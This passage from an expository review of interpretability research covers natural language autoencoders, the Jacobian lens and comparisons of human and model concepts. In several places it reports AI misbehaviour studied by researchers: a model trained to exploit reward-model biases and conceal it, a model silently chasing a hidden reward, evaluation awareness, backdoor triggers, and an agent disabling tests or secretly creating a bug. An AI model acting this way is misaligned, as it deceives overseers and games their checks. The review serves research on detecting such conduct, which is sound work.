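Two models that train together might develop a private code, for example by storing information in the order of the passages rather than in what the words mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by altering the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow as training went on. Condensing them to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but condensing also removes information. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning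 of the text.

The descriptions often contain false claims. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of the couplet about the carrot, the description of its activation correctly mentioned a rabbit, but it also quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in each description and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a Joseon dynasty chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. The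 researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and give little weight to any one detail.

All of this concerns claims about the text, which anyone can check by rereading it. Rereading can't verify claims about the model itself, such as that it suspects it is being tested, and nobody knows whether those claims have a similar error rate. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes it as turning Claude's "thoughts into text" but gives the same warning.

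### Turning an edited description into an activation

Because the reconstructor converts text into activations, researchers can also use it for interventions. They edit a description, reconstruct both versions and subtract one result from the other. The difference, Δ, should represent the change in meaning. They then add it to the model's activation, scaled to a chosen fraction α of that activation's length:

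h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on the couplet. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description at the line break. With α at 0.5 or more, Claude Opus 4.6 no longer ended the poem with "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering succeeded about half the time. Some of the other completions were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an autoencoder at the layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme.

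This edit contains the word "mouse", so Δ might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned anything. The second experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt specified a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description at the end of the reward formula so that even numbers brought a penalty. They averaged the vectors from five descriptions and added the result at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

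The edit mentions no particular number, so it probably acts on something before the model chooses an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures what the model believes about its situation. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which Δ carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The altered state could then be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

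The user had asked for an odd number, and without the system prompt the model always gave one, so the vector might have worked simply by erasing the information about the reward, without making the model represent a penalty. Repeating the experiment with a user who asks for any number would help distinguish these explanations, because only a penalty should then push the answers towards odd numbers. The original effect also depends on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

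Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a vector that affects the model roughly as a reader would expect from the change. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true, because Δ can be calculated from a false description too. Adding a "mouse" vector could change the rhyme even if the model had never planned "rabbit". The evidence for a plan is stronger in the rhyming case because the earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found one at the same line break by a different method.

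### Identifying an activation and describing it

The main objection to natural language autoencoders concerns the reconstruction score itself. Šekrst and Geld argue roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a description according to how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.
2. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor has to know which one it is, but not what it does in the model.
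3. A description can contain both kinds of information. It might mention that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second explains its role.
4. Replacing the second part changes the score only by moving the reconstruction. A false account of the role, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, will score just as well if it leads to a vector equally close to the original.
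5. A good score therefore doesn't show that the account of the role is true.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their objective doesn't require a description to have any relation in meaning to the activation. The fourth step matters most, and it is more convincing for some claims than for others. If an activation represents a rabbit, mentioning a rabbit should help the reconstructor because the claim is true, so a description that identifies the activation will largely describe its contents too. But it could still be wrong about what the contents are for. "Rabbit" could be the planned rhyme, the subject of the poem or a word that often appears near "carrot", and the reconstructor might produce similar vectors from all three descriptions.

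When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, though the trend was noisy. Removing a false claim on a related subject also hurt more than removing an unrelated one. The first result seems to suggest that the reconstructor responds to truth, but Šekrst and Geld point out that closeness to the text would explain both, since true claims are usually the closest to it. If falsehood itself lowered the score, the rate of false claims should also have fallen during training.

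Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the objection on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He gave the reconstructor two candidate descriptions of an activation and checked which one produced a vector closer to that activation. When the wrong description was of an activation from a different conversation, the right one produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons. In a separate test with 40 activations to choose from, the reconstructor matched a description to its own activation 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance.

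He then had another model rewrite each description to make one claim false, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

| Change to the description | Average increase in the reconstruction's error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
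| Light rewording, with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Replaced with the description of another conversation | 23.86° |

The error here is the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation. True claims in new words raised the error more than a false claim in almost the same words. As in the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording raised the error only a little overall, so a private code in the wording doesn't explain the failure.

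This is good support for Šekrst and Geld, but the experiment is small, and Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true, although such descriptions often contain false details. If the rewriting model sometimes altered a claim that was already false, the original would have no advantage over the altered version, and the result would move towards 50%. The activation also may not record whether a conversation was about trademarks or copyright, in which case no description could recover it. The experiment tested only claims about the text, and descriptions of the model's plans might do better or worse.

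### Evidence that doesn't depend on the score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the autoencoder as a source of hypotheses and support each case study with another method rather than relying on reconstruction alone. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training data, searched for it, and found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with replies still in the original language.

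In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A graph of feature contributions, like the one in the Texas experiment, also showed an early answer ending in 91 that outweighed the tool's result.

Šekrst and Geld accept these cases but argue that such checks are missing where they matter most. One example is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. According to Anthropic, descriptions of the model's activations indicated this on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from thinking of tests, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more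 realistic. But a measure of how artificial a prompt looks could behave the same way. The results are good evidence that the model represents tests and ordinary use differently, but weaker evidence that it believes it is being tested.

An implanted falsehood gives researchers something closer to a known answer against which to check the descriptions. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out why the model behaved oddly, without access to its training data. The agent found the underlying cause in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder, and in less than 3% with other tools. Some of the autoencoder's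 descriptions named the Oxford study, although its own training texts didn't mention it.

That name could have come from the verbaliser's own weights instead of the activation. The verbaliser started as a copy of the deceptive model, so its weights also contained the invented study.

Verbalisers that never learned the secret provide cleaner evidence. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders trained on four original models to study copies finetuned on the guessing game. They ran the same prompt through a copy and its original, subtracted one activation from the other, and had the verbaliser describe the difference. It named the secret word for most of the copies, and since it had never been trained on them, the word had to come from the difference between the activations.

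Another experiment combined activations from separate prompts, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The verbaliser named the expected fourth word ("queen" in this example) in 80% to 87% of its descriptions and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. It couldn't have done this by recovering the original text, because no text had produced the combined vector. This is good evidence that a verbaliser can correctly name the word a vector stands for. The experiment didn't test descriptions that make a full claim, such as that the model is hiding a motive.

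Some information may be impossible to report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Such a model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other techniques can detect it in the activations. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 also leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some of that may be noise or detail that would take too many words to describe, and some may be information the verbaliser cannot express.

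## How much of a model's processing can be put into words

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, calculates a list of words directly from an activation and the model's own weights, whereas a verbaliser relies on a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The words accounted for only a small part of each activation, which could suggest that most of what a model represents can't be translated.

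### From an activation to a list of words

The J-lens builds on an older method, the logit lens, which takes an activation h from an earlier layer and applies the unembedding matrix W to it as if it were the final value of the residual stream:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h)).

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the token scores into probabilities. The method works well near the end of the model but badly in earlier layers, because a direction that stands for "spider" halfway through may not be the one that makes the model write "spider" at the end.

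The J-lens corrects for this by estimating what the remaining layers do to an activation on average. Suppose someone slightly increases one entry of the activation at position t. The final residual stream will change a little, both at t and at every later position t′. The rates of change, for each entry of the activation and each entry of the final vector, form a matrix called the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens and averaged over sequences and positions:

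J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), with t′ ≥ t.

Each layer has its own J. The readout is the logit lens with J inserted:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

In a toy model with two words and two-entry activations, "spider" has the direction (1, 0) at the final layer and "the" has the direction (0, 1). The remaining layers swap the two entries on average. For the activation (0.2, 2), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0.2 and "the" a score of 2, ignoring rescaling. The J-lens first applies J, which turns the activation into (2, 0.2), so "spider" scores 2 and "the" scores 0.2. A word's J-lens vector is its direction at the earlier layer, given by its row of the matrix W J. For "spider", this vector is (0, 1).

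On a single prompt, a direction might make the model say "eight" only because the prompt asks about legs. Averaging over many unrelated passages tends to remove such effects, leaving the direction's general tendency to make the model say a word, immediately or later. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call this averaging the conceptual heart of the method.

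On a prompt with the answer "red" and Mars as an unspoken intermediate step, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before about 58% of the model's depth it gave only fragments such as "vah". Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known unspoken steps like this one. The J-lens recovered the steps more reliably on all six, though its advantage was modest on two.

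### J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so with enough J-lens vectors one could rebuild any activation exactly. That would reveal nothing about which words matter. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sums of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ,

where the v's are any k J-lens vectors and none of the a's is negative. J-space is the set of all such sums, with k usually at most 25. An activation's J-space component is the point in J-space closest to it, which the researchers find with an approximate search. The rest of the activation is the remainder.

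The split depends on k. Suppose the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.5, 2.5). With k = 1, the closest point is 2.9 times the third vector, or (1.74, 2.32), which leaves a remainder of (−0.24, 0.18). With k = 2, the first two vectors rebuild the activation with no remainder.

Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of k, the number of J-lens vectors used to reconstruct an activation, somewhat arbitrary. They chose 25 because in the middle layers, after a median of about 25 vectors, adding another improved the reconstruction less than adding a random direction did. With that many vectors, J-space never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions could explain.

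Twenty-five words may express fewer than 25 ideas. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that reading out the contents as tokens inflates the count, because several words may describe one object or scene. An experiment with word lists supports this. After the model had read only "shark", the J-lens showed "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at a time across the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. So "whale" in a readout may be one of several words that together stand for something like "sea life", rather than a sign that the model represents a whale.

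### Swapping soccer for rugby

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens readout at the colon just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". The vectors used for this readout can also be used for interventions.

They then ran the prompt again and exchanged the two sports inside the activations. Let v₁ be the J-lens vector for "Soccer" and v₂ the one for "Rugby". The researchers find the numbers c₁ and c₂ for which c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ comes closest to the activation h, and exchange them:

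h → h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂.

If c₁ was 3 and c₂ was 0.5, the swap makes c₁ 0.5 and c₂ 3. The part of the activation outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same. After this swap, the model answered "Rugby".

The result is less surprising than it looks, because the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is by definition a direction that tends to make the model say "Rugby". A better test swaps a concept that is not the answer. The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". On 50 such two-step prompts, swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

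The vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8", so the swap might be changing the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the unspoken concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. The Texas experiment provided the same kind of evidence, but it used a substitute network and this one did not.

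Swaps work better for some concepts than for others. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, and swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials. Swaps between number words never succeeded at normal strength. Either the model handles small numbers outside J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words don't match how the model represents them.

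### Splitting a concept's vector

These swaps show that J-lens vectors affect the output, but the rest of the activation might also affect it, so Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of each concept in two. They first built a vector for the concept without using the J-lens, by recording the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then separated this vector into its J-space component, using 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space component held a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance.

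The researchers then repeated the "think of a sport" experiment over fourteen categories, using each part of the vector in place of the J-lens vectors. A trial counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five outputs. In a second experiment, they did the same for the unspoken step in 90 two-step questions. The J-space component held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance in this experiment, and a trial counted as a success only if the new answer ranked first.

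| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers stopped later layers from putting the concept back into J-space. The remainder then had almost no effect, so most of its previous effect had come through J-space.

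One weakness of the first experiment is that Gurnee and colleagues rescaled both parts to the same size. The J-space part had 6.5% of the variance, and variance depends on squared length, so it was only about a quarter as long as the whole vector. Rescaling therefore strengthened it almost four times as much as the remainder. The 59% measures how effective the J-space direction is for its size, and may exaggerate its effect in normal use. The 5% is easier to interpret, because the remainder did almost nothing even at close to its natural proportion.

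The task also favoured J-space because the model had to say a particular word, and J-lens vectors are the directions that make it do that. The two-step questions are better evidence because the swapped concept was never the answer. The remainder had noticeably more effect on those questions, but the J-space component was still twice as effective, despite accounting for a small fraction of the variance.

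### Properties the model uses without naming them

Other tasks hardly depend on J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same passage after two questions, one asking for the next word and the other asking for that word's part of speech. The model answered the first question with "unacceptable", an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens readouts for the passage. After the second question, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage, and the model answered correctly.

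The results were similar for tense, dialect, tone and other properties. The model always predicted text that fitted the property, such as "colour" in a passage with British spelling. So the model used the property after both questions, but the property's name entered J-space mainly when the question called for it.

Even a word in J-space may have no role in the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whatever the task was. After the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage, and it still reported a change of language when they inserted a French sentence.

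The model apparently represents the language in at least two ways, and the swap changed only one of them. Checking an implanted fact by asking questions can therefore be misleading, because an intervention can change the model's answers while its other behaviour still reflects the original information.

### The other 90%

Even if J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance, that figure doesn't establish how much of a model's processing people can translate. One reason is that variance measures size, and a larger signal need not contain more information or matter more. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), a community article about the method, makes the point about information. Suppose one feature is equally likely to be 10 or −10, and another is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Each carries one bit of information, but the first has a hundred times the variance of the second.

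J-space is a small component, but some tasks depend heavily on it. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. But the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, so the remainder is important too.

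The more serious problem is that other methods can read some of what lies outside J-space. The researchers built a probe for tense and removed its J-space component. A past-tense sentence still shifted the probe's output by six standard deviations, while "past" was far down the J-lens ranking. Character counts are another example. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed-width lines, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. Yet the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku had found a character count, an ordinary human concept, and had changed the line breaks by intervening on it.

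Sparse autoencoder features provide similar evidence. After excluding features that simply triggered the next word, the researchers found that at most about 15% of the features in a layer's dictionary lined up with a few J-lens vectors. Many of the others concerned syntax and bookkeeping. One was active on the loop variable in code that counts down, and another on the first digit of a page range in a citation. These labels need the same testing as any others, but they use only human concepts.

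The 10% is therefore the share of an activation's variance that a short list of single words can capture. It doesn't measure the interpretability gap, which is what remains unexplained after researchers have combined the J-lens with probes, autoencoders and interventions. The words in J-space may also be wrong translations, and Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of some readouts.

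### Implanting content through what a model would say

The swaps suggest that a model reasons silently with representations of things it could say. If so, training it to say something different when asked should also change its behaviour when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. Start the model on a task, such as fixing a program, and stop it partway through.
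2. Add a question that invites reflection, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Have the original model write a reflection on the situation, with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution (its written guidelines for Claude) in the prompt.
4. Remove the principles and train the model to produce the reflection. The rest of the text is context only, so the model gets no direct training on how to do the task.

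The researchers used ten thousand task prompts from the company's training environments. In one training example, the model had disabled part of a program to suppress a test failure, and the reflection described this as deceptive.

They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise a session in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. In the other, its instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to increase fees. Another model graded its dishonesty from 0 to 1, and the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on the first test and from 0.38 to 0.05 on the second.

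After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-lens readouts, before the model had written anything. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 such words raised the trained model's score on the first test from 0.07 to 0.22, close to the original model's 0.25, which the removal did not change. On the second test, removing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. The implanted content therefore seems to explain most of the improvement on the first test and less of it on the second.

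This is good evidence that training a model on what it would say can change what it does even when it doesn't say it. But the training content was a set of general principles, which the model could presumably already state and apply. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the method can implant anything more specific. A new fact would be harder to implant, since the model would have to learn it as well as recall it, although the J-lens did reveal traces of an implanted belief about reward models in another Claude model.

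### Other models, early layers and longer words

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. The company's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), links to code for the method and reports that Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

The Hugging Face article reports a test of a version of the spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. "Spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This supports using the J-lens to read other models, but it is only one prompt, and a readout can't show whether J-space has the same causal role in Gemma as in Claude.

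In roughly the first third of a model, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. They also found a change at about the same depth without using the lens, by giving the model a blend of two country names in place of one. In early layers the activation followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the model's depth it usually settled close to one country or the other. The lens therefore seems to start producing readable words at about the depth where the model's processing changes, but earlier layers could still contain something the model could put into words.

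The J-lens and a verbaliser can also give conflicting results. For the English prompt that Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions of early positions in the prompt mentioned Russian, but the J-lens showed no Russian-specific words at the same positions. The J-lens may have missed a representation of Russian, particularly as this comparison used only one layer, or the autoencoder's descriptions may be false. The autoencoder helped to find faulty training data, which makes its descriptions more plausible but doesn't show what the model represented at those positions.

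Each J-lens vector stands for a single token, which is the method's most obvious limit. "Photosynthesis" takes several tokens, so the lens can show only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a second method, the template lens. For each word, they averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear in a set of passages, then adjusted the average to pick out what distinguished that word from others. The template lens recovered "photosynthesis", and using it to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But researchers have to choose the words in advance, and the lens sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the steps leading to it.

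A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" gives concepts but not propositions, because it doesn't show how the three are related. Longer words would not fix this. The J-lens also takes every label from a vocabulary built for human text, so if the remainder includes concepts that people lack, the lens cannot name them.

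## Whether models have concepts that people lack

With better tools, researchers may find features they have missed and correct labels they got wrong. But if a model sorts things into categories that people don't have, even a perfect account of its activations would be hard to put into human terms. There are theoretical reasons to expect models and people to form similar categories, and researchers have begun to test how similar they are.

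### Why different systems might form the same concepts

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one way of representing the world. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene, so a model that learns enough from either images or text should represent the scene itself.

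Huh and colleagues compare two models by listing, for every item, the k items with the closest vectors in each model, then calculating what share of the two lists overlaps. Suppose the nearest neighbours of a dog are a wolf, a fox, a cat and a horse in one model, and a wolf, a fox, a kennel and a bone in the other. Two of the four match, so the overlap is 0.5. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used pictures from Wikipedia for the first and the pictures' captions for the second.

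Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models. But the similarity between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Their argument for convergence has several premises, and each is open to an objection:

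- **All data come from the same world.** But different data can carry different information. Huh and colleagues note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.
- **The more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them.** But "fewer" may still be many, and the tasks may not be the ones people face. A model that predicts fixed-width text needs to count characters, which most readers never do.
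- **A larger model is more likely to be capable of learning the best representation.** But it can also learn more of the alternatives. Huh and colleagues reply that networks prefer simple solutions, though what is simple for a network may not be simple for a person.

Other researchers question the measurements. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), better models are more alike only on the nearest-neighbour measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes this to mean that some of the agreement may come from chance correlations. It adds that even real agreement would not settle what a representation is about. Two models could group the same pictures together, and we still might not know whether a given state means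 "tiger" and is sometimes applied to cars by mistake, or means "tiger or car".

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of this alignment in terms of the probabilities of events in the world. Those probabilities are not a representation, so the paper argues that representations can't converge on them. This problem seems fixable, since models could converge on a representation *of* the probabilities, but someone would still have to describe that representation.

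The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, in 2021. It makes a more direct claim about human concepts:

1. A short summary of most systems captures nearly everything about them that matters far away. A room contains an astronomical number of air molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough for most predictions about its effects elsewhere. The objection is that small details sometimes have large effects, as when one changed letter in a gene causes a disease.
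2. Many kinds of mind will learn these summaries, because they all need to predict distant effects. However, which effects matter depends on what the system is trying to predict, and a system with much more memory has less need for short summaries.
3. Everyday human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind. But some depend on human purposes. A weed, for example, is a plant that somebody doesn't want.

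A simpler reason for a language model to learn the concept "weed" is that people write about weeds. Training on human text should therefore give models many human concepts even if both hypotheses are false. But models may also learn concepts that people lack, since distinctions no writer had in mind could help predict text.

### How closely models match human concepts

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and has to supply the word, in this case "moon". Llama 3 70B gave exactly the intended word 79.5% of the time after one worked example and 89.5% after 24.

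The researchers then compared the model's activations for these descriptions with human judgements. On a standard list of word pairs, the similarity between activations correlated at 0.78 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word vectors. The activations also predicted people's ratings on particular scales, such as the speed of animals. Across 52 combinations of a category and a scale, the median correlation was 0.82.

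The match was weaker when people had to choose the odd one out of three pictured objects. The activations predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and the highest achievable score is about 68% because people disagree with each other. The model did worst when people had relied on colour or texture. Among 67 models, those that found the right word more than 70% of the time organised the concepts in similar ways, while the weakest varied more. Huh and colleagues also found that better models were more alike.

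This is good evidence that the activations contain much of the structure of human concepts. It's weaker evidence that models use this structure, since, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, models may not use these representations when they write ordinary text.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examines what models might miss without a body. The researchers asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Some scales concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Others concerned movement, such as how much people use their torso, and the rest covered matters such as emotion. The researchers compared the ratings with two large surveys of people and checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The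 table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini combined |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion and other non-sensorimotor scales | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on scales related to vision, so some of this gap may come from the training data rather than from a permanent limit. The models are also old, and the study compared only the ratings they gave, not their activations.

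A model with a poor grasp of how flowers smell lacks part of a human concept. This doesn't mean that it has a concept people lack, but it does matter for translation. "Flower" may be the best available label for a direction in the model's internal representations and still suggest things to a human reader that the model doesn't represent.

The third comparison, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), found that models share people's broad categories but not their finer structure. The researchers took 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, grouped the items by their vectors in more than 40 models, and compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement reached about 0.55 at the models' best layers.

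People had also rated how typical each item was of its category. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. For most models, the correlation between these ratings and how close an item's vector was to its category's vector (such as "robin" to "bird") was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress their concepts more aggressively than people do and lose nuance as a result. Their measure adds two quantities. The first is how much information, in bits, an item's group gives about which item it is. If eight items form two equal groups, knowing the group narrows eight possibilities to four, which is 1 bit. The second is how far the vectors in each group spread out around their average. The models' groups had a lower total than the human categories at every number of groups tested. But the comparison seems to favour the models, because the method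 that formed their groups works by minimising that spread within groups, while people chose their categories for other reasons.

The weak typicality result may also depend on which vectors the researchers used, which were mostly those for single words at the model's input. The correlations were even weaker in the layers that best separated the categories. But Xu, Zhang and colleagues used activations from full descriptions and recovered many graded human ratings, and *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* reports that neurons found by steering match human judgements significantly better than word or sentence vectors do. The model may therefore encode the finer structure in a form that the distance between two word vectors doesn't capture.

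All these comparisons start with human words, so a model could have thousands of concepts that people lack and still get the same scores.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a better place to look for such concepts, because AlphaZero learned without human examples and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts new to people and then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

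They started from how AlphaZero chooses a move, which involves comparing sequences of future moves. For a given position, they took the sequence it preferred and one it judged worse, then looked for a vector whose inner product with AlphaZero's activations was higher along the preferred sequence. Many vectors met this condition, so they chose one with as few nonzero entries as possible. They used the positions with the highest inner products as examples of the concept.

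A vector found in this way could be meaningless, or it could stand for something every strong player already knows. The researchers therefore applied two filters:

- **Teachability:** They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new examples. A concept passed only if these examples taught the weaker version more than other positions did.
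- **Novelty:** They found the main directions along which AlphaZero's activations vary in its own games, and did the same for games between people. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games could rebuild its vector more accurately than those from human games.

The second filter is an indirect test of what people know. A player might understand an idea that rarely appears in recorded games, perhaps because opponents usually prevent it.

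Each grandmaster worked through 36 to 48 puzzles. They first tried to find the best move on their own, then studied puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no name or definition for any concept. All four scored higher on the final puzzles than on the first ones, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

With so few puzzles, the smallest improvement was only one or two extra correct answers. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to the puzzles or from learning to consider moves that look strange. Since "correct" meant the move AlphaZero would play, a player who found an equally good alternative got no credit.

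Still, the results suggest that people can learn an unfamiliar concept before it has a name. A child learns "dog" from examples long before they can define it, and the grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's concepts in a similar way. If they can now apply a concept to new positions, it has become a human concept, at least for them.

Learning a concept is different from translating it, though, since a grandmaster might find the right moves without being able to say what the positions have in common. The examples also can't fully determine what the grandmaster learned, just as Quine's linguist couldn't be sure what "gavagai" meant. A narrower rule could give the right move in every puzzle and fail elsewhere. A stronger test would use puzzles where the concept and the rules most similar to it lead to different moves.

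### Training a new word for a concept

In a language model, researchers can give a concept a word and ask the model what it means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, describe a method that works as follows:

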